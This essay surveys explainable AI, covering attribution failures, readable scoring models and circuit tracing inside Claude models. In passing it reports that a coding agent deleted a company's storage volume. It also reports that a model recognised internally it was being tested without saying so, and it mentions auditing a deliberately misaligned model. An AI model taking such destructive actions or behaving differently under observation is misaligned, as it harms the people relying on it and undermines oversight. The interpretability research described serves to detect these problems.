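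A removal test may also fail to show whether an explanation matches the model. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested explanations of networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the single location that an explanation credited most reversed the network's choice about half the time, and three explanation methods did almost equally well by this measure. Yet the methods gave conflicting results about which kind of information the networks relied on.

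### The impossibility theorem

Some failures come from the mathematics of the methods. Suppose two models estimate risk from debt alone, and the applicant owes 20,000 while the reference applicant owes 5,000. In model A, risk rises steadily from 0.20 at 5,000 to 0.50 at 20,000. In model B, it rises from 0.20 at 5,000 to 0.60 at 15,000, then falls steadily to 0.50 at 20,000. SHAP attributes the same 0.30 difference in risk to debt in both models. But paying off 1,000 would lower the applicant's risk under model A and raise it under model B.

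*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. Let f be the model, x the applicant's file and φⱼ the share of input j.

- The method is complete if φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − the average of f over the reference cases.
- It is linear if, whenever f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the share φⱼ is what xⱼ would get from fⱼ alone.

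The theorem assumes that the reference cases include values of the input outside the range the user is asking about, such as debts well below 20,000. It also assumes that the model could come from a varied enough family. For any behaviour near x, the family must include models that behave that way near x and follow any continuous pattern made of two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but a family containing only weighted sums does not.

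Now suppose the user wants to know whether the risk near 20,000 rises with debt (behaviour g₀) or falls (g₁), and has only the shares to go on. Spec is the probability of correctly recognising g₀, and Sens is the probability of correctly recognising g₁. Each is the worst case over all the models that behave that way. Whatever rule the user applies to the shares,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof relies on completeness, which ties the shares to the reference cases. Changing how the model behaves far from the applicant can give debt any share without affecting how the model behaves near 20,000.

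This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. These results mean that people shouldn't use Shapley shares to predict what changing an input would do, though they don't make the shares wrong as a way of dividing credit.

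*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are correlated. If debt and the number of credit cards rise together, one model may rely more on debt while an equally accurate model relies more on the number of cards. A faithful ranking then has to change when the lender switches models, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. This matters less for a past decision, because the model is fixed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scoring correlated inputs separately can fail even for very simple functions, but that scoring them as a group can work.

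### Using attributions for narrower questions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from such failures that important decisions should be made with readable models, but defenders of attribution reply that it is still useful for more limited tasks, such as debugging. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments suggest that an engineer who already suspects a visible shortcut, such as a hospital tag, can use a saliency map to look for it. She has to choose images that contain the tag and compute the map for the group linked to it. She may lose some time to a false alarm, but she can check the result by removing the tag and running the network again.

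Another use is to answer a precise question that the user states beforehand. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In their example, the question is whether a 5 percent change in a group of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output never changes too abruptly. That many runs is easy with a small scoring model but takes a lot of computation with a large language model. The lender has an even narrower question, how often its model would decline the same file with a debt of 14,000, and 100 runs give a useful answer.

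An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead people about the world. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. SHAP and LIME would then assign age some importance, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that a patient's age affects the risk of the disease. Haufe and colleagues want developers to define what counts as a correct explanation for each purpose, and to test their methods on data where they already know the correct explanation.

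Someone can also deliberately build a discriminatory model so that its standard explanations look harmless. Anyone investigating discrimination should therefore compare the model's decisions across groups as well as examine its explanations.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions. A regulator or an applicant's expert who is reviewing one loan refusal could begin with these questions:

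- Which version of the model does the explanation concern, and does it explain the decision or the estimated risk?
- Does it claim that the named reasons were necessary for the refusal, were enough to cause it, or had the largest shares in it?
- Whom did the lender compare the applicant with? Shanklin and colleagues favour someone just above the approval threshold, because the letter is supposed to explain why she fell short.
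- Do repeated runs of the explanation method give the same reasons?
- Has the method found a planted cause in a similar model, and how often did it raise a false alarm?
- Which other methods did the lender try, and what reasons did they give? A lender that tried six could have reported the most convenient one.
- What happens to the decision when the lender changes the named inputs to realistic values, and when it changes other inputs instead?

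The last question matters most because it tests the explanation on the disputed decision. If the lender blames the three missed payments, the reviewer can ask it to rerun the application without them, and then with them restored and a different postcode. If neither change leads to approval, the lender should try both together, since either problem might have been enough for a refusal. But if changing the postcode leads to approval and removing the missed payments does not, the lender's explanation is wrong, however well the explanation method did in other tests.

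## Choosing a model that people can read

A lender that scores applicants with a points table doesn't have to test whether its explanations match the model, because the table is both the model and the explanation. Rudin argues for using readable models in important decisions, partly on logical grounds and partly on evidence that they predict about as well as complex ones. Whether people make better decisions with readable models is a separate question.

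### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation matched the black box completely, the lender could use it in place of the black box. If it agrees with the black box for only 90 percent of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10 percent, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

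This works for explanations of a whole model. If a short list of rules gave the same answer as the black box for every possible applicant, the lender would lose nothing by switching to the list, even if the black box worked differently.

The argument is weaker for explanations of a single decision. A statement such as "She would have got the loan with a debt of 14,000" can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running it. But the statement doesn't help decide the next application, so the lender still needs the black box. Rudin notes that a large model made of logical rules can have a small explanation for each case. For example, a decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions per case can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to take in, but ten answers fully explain any one refusal. A true explanation can therefore be much shorter than the model, but with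 a large neural network, short true statements usually answer only one narrow question, and someone has to check each of them.

Rudin also warns that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a formula that includes race could closely match such a model's outputs and lead readers to conclude wrongly that race was the reason for a prediction. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted such a formula to COMPAS scores. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's separate finding about error rates.

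Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get each one wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. With five pieces of information, the figure is about 5 percent.

### Points tables, rule lists and curves

Rudin gives an example of a points table for estimating whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A program called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points:

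| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total converts into a risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

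A man released at 24 with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, a risk of 88.1 percent. If the ordinance arrest was really someone else's, he has two prior arrests, 2 points and a risk of 73.1 percent. His risk would also be 73.1 percent if the prison had released him after his 25th birthday with the same record.

He can work all this out by hand and see what to object to. The table counts arrests instead of convictions, and one birthday changes his risk by 15 percentage points.

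A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits decides the case. Rudin's example comes from a program called CORELS, which used data from Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
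4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. A defence lawyer would notice this immediately, whereas with a black box she might need thousands of cases to discover it.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least one training case in 100 to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

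An additive model gives each input its own curve:

output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For example, the curve for debt might be flat up to 5,000, rise steeply between 5,000 and 15,000, and then level off. To explain a decision, the lender reads one number off each curve and adds them up. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes several ways to learn the curves. Explainable Boosting Machines build them from decision trees, while Neural Additive Models use a neural network for each input. Either way, a person can look at the finished curves without following the calculations that produced them.

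Plain additive models can't represent the extra effect of inputs occurring together. In the earlier loan example, adding the separate effects of the applicant's debt and missed payments to the starting risk gives 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.60 instead of 0.80. The lender refuses only people above 0.60, so it would approve her if it used this model.

Engineers can fix this by adding a surface for a pair of inputs, like a contour map with debt on one axis and missed payments on the other. But Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces these models learn in practice are too irregular to interpret or check against what experts know. Koike's version restricts each surface to one simple shape. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

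Size also matters, because rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow (*How Simple Can It Get?*, 2026). Anyone can read one of the 250 trees in the payment-fraud model described earlier, but few people could make sense of all 250 added together.

### Accuracy on loans, reoffending and health

Rudin reports that the three-rule list made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS on the Broward County data. This is weaker evidence than it seems that readable models can match complex ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is secret rather than complex. She also cites studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning did.

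The evidence is mixed on whether readable credit-scoring models predict as well as black boxes. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes. But *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so this gain means ranking three to five more such pairs correctly out of every 100.

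Regulated consumer lenders have mostly stayed with readable scorecards. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) suggests using a black box to help build one. Engineers train the black box on every available input, use a post-hoc method to find the most important inputs, and then train a readable model on those alone. This removed more than 80 percent of the inputs without reducing accuracy.

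Newer comparisons on other tables of data also show small gaps. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an additive model for detecting heart disease scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for a set of boosted decision trees and 0.8440 for a large neural network designed for tables. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while the neural network took more than 19 minutes.

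The gap was larger in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The study also tested Rudin's argument by making predictions from the black box's explanations alone. These predictions were nearly as accurate as the black box's own, and the study concludes that a lender can keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown. This result is an average, so it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation for any particular applicant.

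Some neural networks do better than the usual readable models even on data in tables. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that was designed to be interpretable and beat those models on nearly every dataset tried. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. So a lender that tries one readable method and finds it inaccurate hasn't shown that it needs a black box.

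Rudin suggests that the gaps in accuracy are often small because data are limited and uncertain. Many different models may then fit the data almost equally well, and if enough models do, at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible for loans and reoffending, where luck affects the outcome, but it doesn't prove that a simple model exists in any given case. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual applicants, so a lender that switches to a readable one may change who gets a loan.

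People can also make a model more accurate if they can read it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing faults in the data and correcting them.

### Images, language and agents

Readable models do far worse on images and language. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, and that additive models lose accuracy when the result depends on combinations of many inputs. Almost everything in a photograph depends on combinations. A dark pixel is evidence of a dog only if the pixels around it form the right shape, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. An agent's next command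 may also depend on a file it read 100 steps earlier, and nobody has written a points table that can summarise a bank statement or repair a program.

Image models can be made partly readable. Rudin describes a network that learns typical parts of each kind of bird, such as the head of a blue jay, from training photographs. To identify a new bird, it compares parts of the picture with these examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A person can see which examples the network used and how much each one counted, but may not know why it treated two patches of feathers as alike, because the network also learns how to measure similarity.

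Even a partly readable network can be valuable in medicine. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the X-ray machine, not the patient. In her view, a readable model would have made this obvious.

### What people do with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. In most of the experiments, some had a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Everyone within an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any differences had to come from how the researchers presented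 the model.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. For ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better to accept the model's predictions than to adjust them.

The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

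In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so many numbers that they overlooked the strange apartment.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and loan officers or judges might behave differently. The researchers also got a benefit from the readable model that the participants didn't. They could see from its formula that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew which apartment it would misprice. An investigator with a day to study one refusal is in a position more like the researchers' than the participants'.

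### Whether explanations improve decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between options, such as whether a review was genuine. The effect sizes are in standard deviations of participants' accuracy:

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
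| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

An effect of 0.09 would move an average participant from the middle of the AI-only group to about the 54th percentile. Even 0.09 may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which could easily be chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so Haag's results are only weak evidence about readable models in particular.

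*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, also found no significant benefit from explanations. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

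Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. The explanation still raised their confidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overruled the AI's wrong answers 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model led people to rely on the AI more but did not improve their accuracy.

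Some explanations do help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies and found that explanations helped people spot deceptive reviews. They helped little with judging whether a text was positive or negative, because people could already see almost everything the explanations showed. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who learned the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and so at deciding which tasks to leave to the AI. A readable model shows its overall logic without a separate explanation.

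A lender that mainly wants accurate decisions may do better to have people and the AI judge cases separately and then combine their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that this approach beat giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. With skin specialists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy, but combining separate judgements raised it by 3 percentage points.

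An applicant has other reasons to want a readable model. She needs to know why the lender refused her and whether it used the right facts. A true explanation is useful to her even if it doesn't make loan officers more accurate.

### When to insist on a readable model

The case for a readable model is strongest when the inputs are a modest number of named facts, the decision seriously affects someone, and that person has a right to reasons, as with loans and bail. A readable model makes the decision much easier to reconstruct, because an investigator can rerun it on paper and then only has to ask whether the facts were right and the rule was justified.

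Rudin considers a law that would ban black boxes from certain important decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The law would have to define "equally well", since a regulator and a lender might disagree about whether scores of 0.917 and 0.900 count as equal. Her weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems the better place to start, because it would show how much accuracy is at stake before anyone has to give it up. A firm could put little effort into its readable model, but a regulator with the data could try to build a better one.

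Requiring a readable model can hurt some applicants. Suppose a complex model wrongly refuses 3,000 good borrowers a year and a readable one wrongly refuses 3,300. The readable model refuses 300 more good borrowers, but all 3,300 can compare the lender's actual reasons with their own records. If at least 300 more of them get their refusals reversed than would have with the complex model, borrowers as a group are no worse off. That could happen if the lender's files contain many errors, but probably not if they contain few.

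Readable models also have drawbacks for firms. They can take more time and expertise to build, and a company that charges for each prediction may find that nobody will pay for three rules they can copy. These are reasons to pay the developer differently, perhaps with a lump sum, as Rudin suggests, rather than to keep the rules from the people they affect. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that firms can usually disclose a good deal with little downside.

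When a job requires a complex model, a lender can often limit the model to part of the job. A language model could read an applicant's bank statements and fill in her income and debts, and the lender could then use a points table to make the decision. The language model's mistakes would be easy to find, because anyone could compare the figures on the form with the statements. An agent's work is harder to divide this way because no table could choose its commands, but a readable rule can still govern the most dangerous ones. If Railway had required a person to approve every request to delete a storage volume, PocketOS could have kept its database even if nobody understood why the agent tried to delete it.

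## Looking inside a large neural network

A points table could not do a coding agent's job, so anyone who wants to know why Claude Opus 4.6 chose to delete PocketOS's storage volume has to study what happened inside the model. With access to the model's parameters, a researcher can change any number the network computes on the way to an answer and see how the output changes, but first has to work out what the numbers represent. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, is the most direct way to reduce opacity by complexity.

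### Why single units are hard to read

The obvious place to start is the network's units, which many researchers call neurons. A researcher can collect the passages of text that make one unit most active and look for what they have in common, but a unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that this probably happens because a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. Researchers call this superposition.

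*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two units could represent five concepts. In this version of the idea, each concept has its own combination of values:

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Baking | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Football | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Law | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| France | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that concept's row and adds the two results. A text about missed payments sets the units to 1 and 0. Missed payments score 1, baking and France score 0.31, and the other two concepts score below zero. If the layer discards scores below 0.5, it gets the right answer. But a text about both missed payments and football sets the units to 0.19 and 0.59. Each of those concepts now scores only 0.19, while baking, which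 isn't in the text, scores 0.62.

Such mistakes do little harm to the network's performance if few texts combine these concepts. But an investigator cannot interpret either unit on its own, because a value of 0.31 for unit A could come from baking, from France or from a faint trace of missed payments. The parameters are no easier to interpret, because most of them connect one such mixture of concepts to another.

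### Learning a dictionary of features

Researchers therefore look for meaningful combinations of values, like the rows of that table, instead of studying one unit at a time. They call these combinations features and usually find them with a method called dictionary learning. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts the method can find.

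Ameisen and colleagues built a dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Language models like this one contain two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and layers of units then process the information at each token. The dictionary imitates the layers of units:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text, and record the numbers that enter and leave each layer of units.
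2. Train a second network to predict the numbers that leave from the numbers that enter. It has to do this through millions of features, only a few of which should be active at once.
3. Collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and give the feature a label that fits them.

The training in the second step minimises

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y is what the real layers pass on, ŷ is the second network's imitation of it, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. If λ is too low, the imitation is accurate but so many features are active that nobody can follow them. If it is too high, few features are active but they miss much of what the model does. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

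### Tracing a path and testing it

A list of active features still doesn't explain an answer, because it doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, researchers trace the connections between features, a method they call circuit tracing. The contribution of one feature to another is

contribution = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. Researchers can therefore start from the output token, find the features that contributed most to it, and work back to the words of the prompt. The full map of these contributions can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. The software typically removes about 90 percent of the features, which reduces how much the map explains by about 20 percent. Hundreds of features may remain, so researchers group similar ones by hand.

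Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first, and the map showed that it did both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly.

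This map describes the imitation, so the researchers had to check it on the real model. They used intervention tests, in which they changed a feature's activity while the model ran and watched the output. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The second test is more convincing because the researchers could predict both that the answer would change and what it would change to.

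The researchers also gave the model a textbook medical case. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell whether it was weighing two diagnoses against each other.

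An investigator also has to look at the right moment. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" became active before it started the line that ended with that word. When researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Someone who studied only the moment when the model produced "rabbit" would have missed this planning. The researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

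### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition makes a good test because researchers can check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers instead of guessing its meaning from a sample of texts. At school, most people learn to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something different. Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths that run side by side:

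- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- Another works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Another path, of medium precision, lies between the two.

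The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the network needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to be active for every sum of 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two sums have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the total is high enough for both of the first two, it must also be high enough for at least one of the others, so the feature would wrongly be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

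Intervention tests mostly confirmed the paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed correct, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The tests therefore support the division into paths better than they support any exact account of how each path works.

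The model also uses these features in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped it predict the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing that feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before. They propose that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add in a different way.

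### How much the tracing missed

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku differed from the numbers that the real layers pass on by an average of 21.7 percent. It did not necessarily explain the other 78 percent of the computation, because the method took as given which tokens the attention layers draw on. An imitation of a smaller research model, used alone, predicted the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that excluded the easiest tokens. To trace a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts as "error nodes" so that the output matches exactly, but nobody can say what these nodes represent.

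The part missing from the map is sometimes the important one. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The map showed that the model chose B because a feature marked it as the right option, but not how the model identified the right option, which happened in the attention layers. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled capital letters, and almost every node for the scrambled words was an error node. A loan decision in which the model picks "approve" or "decline" may be more like the multiple-choice question than addition. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team later described a version of the method that also traces attention. It confirmed some of the team's earlier guesses, but many questions about attention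 remain open.

Tracing also takes skilled work. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic estimated a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. With 235 features per token, a 3,000-token loan application would activate about 700,000 features before pruning. Each map explains only one output token. At one hour per token, tracing a 500-token assessment would take a person about three months of full-time work, so an investigator would have to choose a few tokens that seem to matter.

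### Whether the features are real

Critics argue that features may depend as much on the dictionary as on the model. Much of the evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues themselves. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. In larger dictionaries, the features were even narrower. A specific feature can also replace a general one in some cases, leaving the general feature to represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". So whether the lender's model has a feature for missed payments could depend on the size of the dictionary the investigator trains.

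The labels given to features can also be wrong. Even with addition, the researchers made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from example texts alone. For instance, they thought the feature for the pair 6 and 9 recognised any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as an applicant's reliability, would presumably be less accurate.

A more basic objection is that the imitation could reach the right output by a different route from the original. In one example, a finer-grained dictionary showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues preferred did not show this. The team later published a note, listed on the Transformer Circuits Thread, about how such imitations go wrong in a toy model.

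Intervention tests are the main reply, because they show what happens in the real model. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good but far from perfect. Predictions were reasonable a few layers after the change and much worse many layers later. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and picked the layers where the change had the largest effect.

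Researchers using different methods have also reached much the same conclusion. Before the Anthropic work, Nikankin and colleagues had studied single units and concluded that language models add by combining many rough rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers. Their results fit a method that computes several remainders separately, such as the remainder after dividing by 10, and then combines them. Ameisen and colleagues see high- and low-precision versions of that method in their features. This is good evidence about addition, but few other tasks have been studied as closely.

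Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues had found dictionary features much easier to interpret than single units. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity takes no more units than it takes features from sparse autoencoders, a common kind of dictionary, and they used this to trace circuits directly through the units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) add in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that although a unit may respond to different things in different texts, it rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

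In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) work directly with the model's parameters. A unit's parameters can be converted into a score for every word the model knows. If the unit represents one clear concept, a few words tend to have extreme scores and the rest score close to zero. The method searches for combinations of parameters with this pattern, without running the model. Approaches like these would address the complaint that features depend on a trained dictionary, but someone still has to decide what each unit or combination means.

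### What the methods are used for in late 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can trace circuits in open-weight models using tools the company released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the tools, reports that several organisations have replicated the method. For closed models, the developers still do most of the tracing.

Some newer methods put a model's internal activity straight into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to turn a set of internal numbers into a written description, and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. The training does not directly reward descriptions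 for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

The researchers studied Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and used the method in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its text didn't mention this. The descriptions also picked up facts about users that the conversation only implied, such as their gender or occupation. This could matter for lending, where a model might infer an applicant's sex from her file even if the form leaves it out. Editing the form would not easily expose that inference, but an investigator with access to the internal activity could look for it, suppress it and see whether the model still refused the loan.

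Another method, the Jacobian lens, appeared in an Anthropic paper in July 2026, according to Bergmann (2026) in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*. It lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation, based on how small changes to its internal numbers affect later ones. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that discards the noisiest measurements and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

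AI systems now do part of this work. In an automated test, agents given the written descriptions investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple search to select units in open-weight models. These units were usually better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Automation could reduce the hours people spend on this work, though they then have to check the agents' conclusions.

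Two of the leading groups have changed their aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now chooses practical safety problems and measures its progress on them. The team had earlier published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

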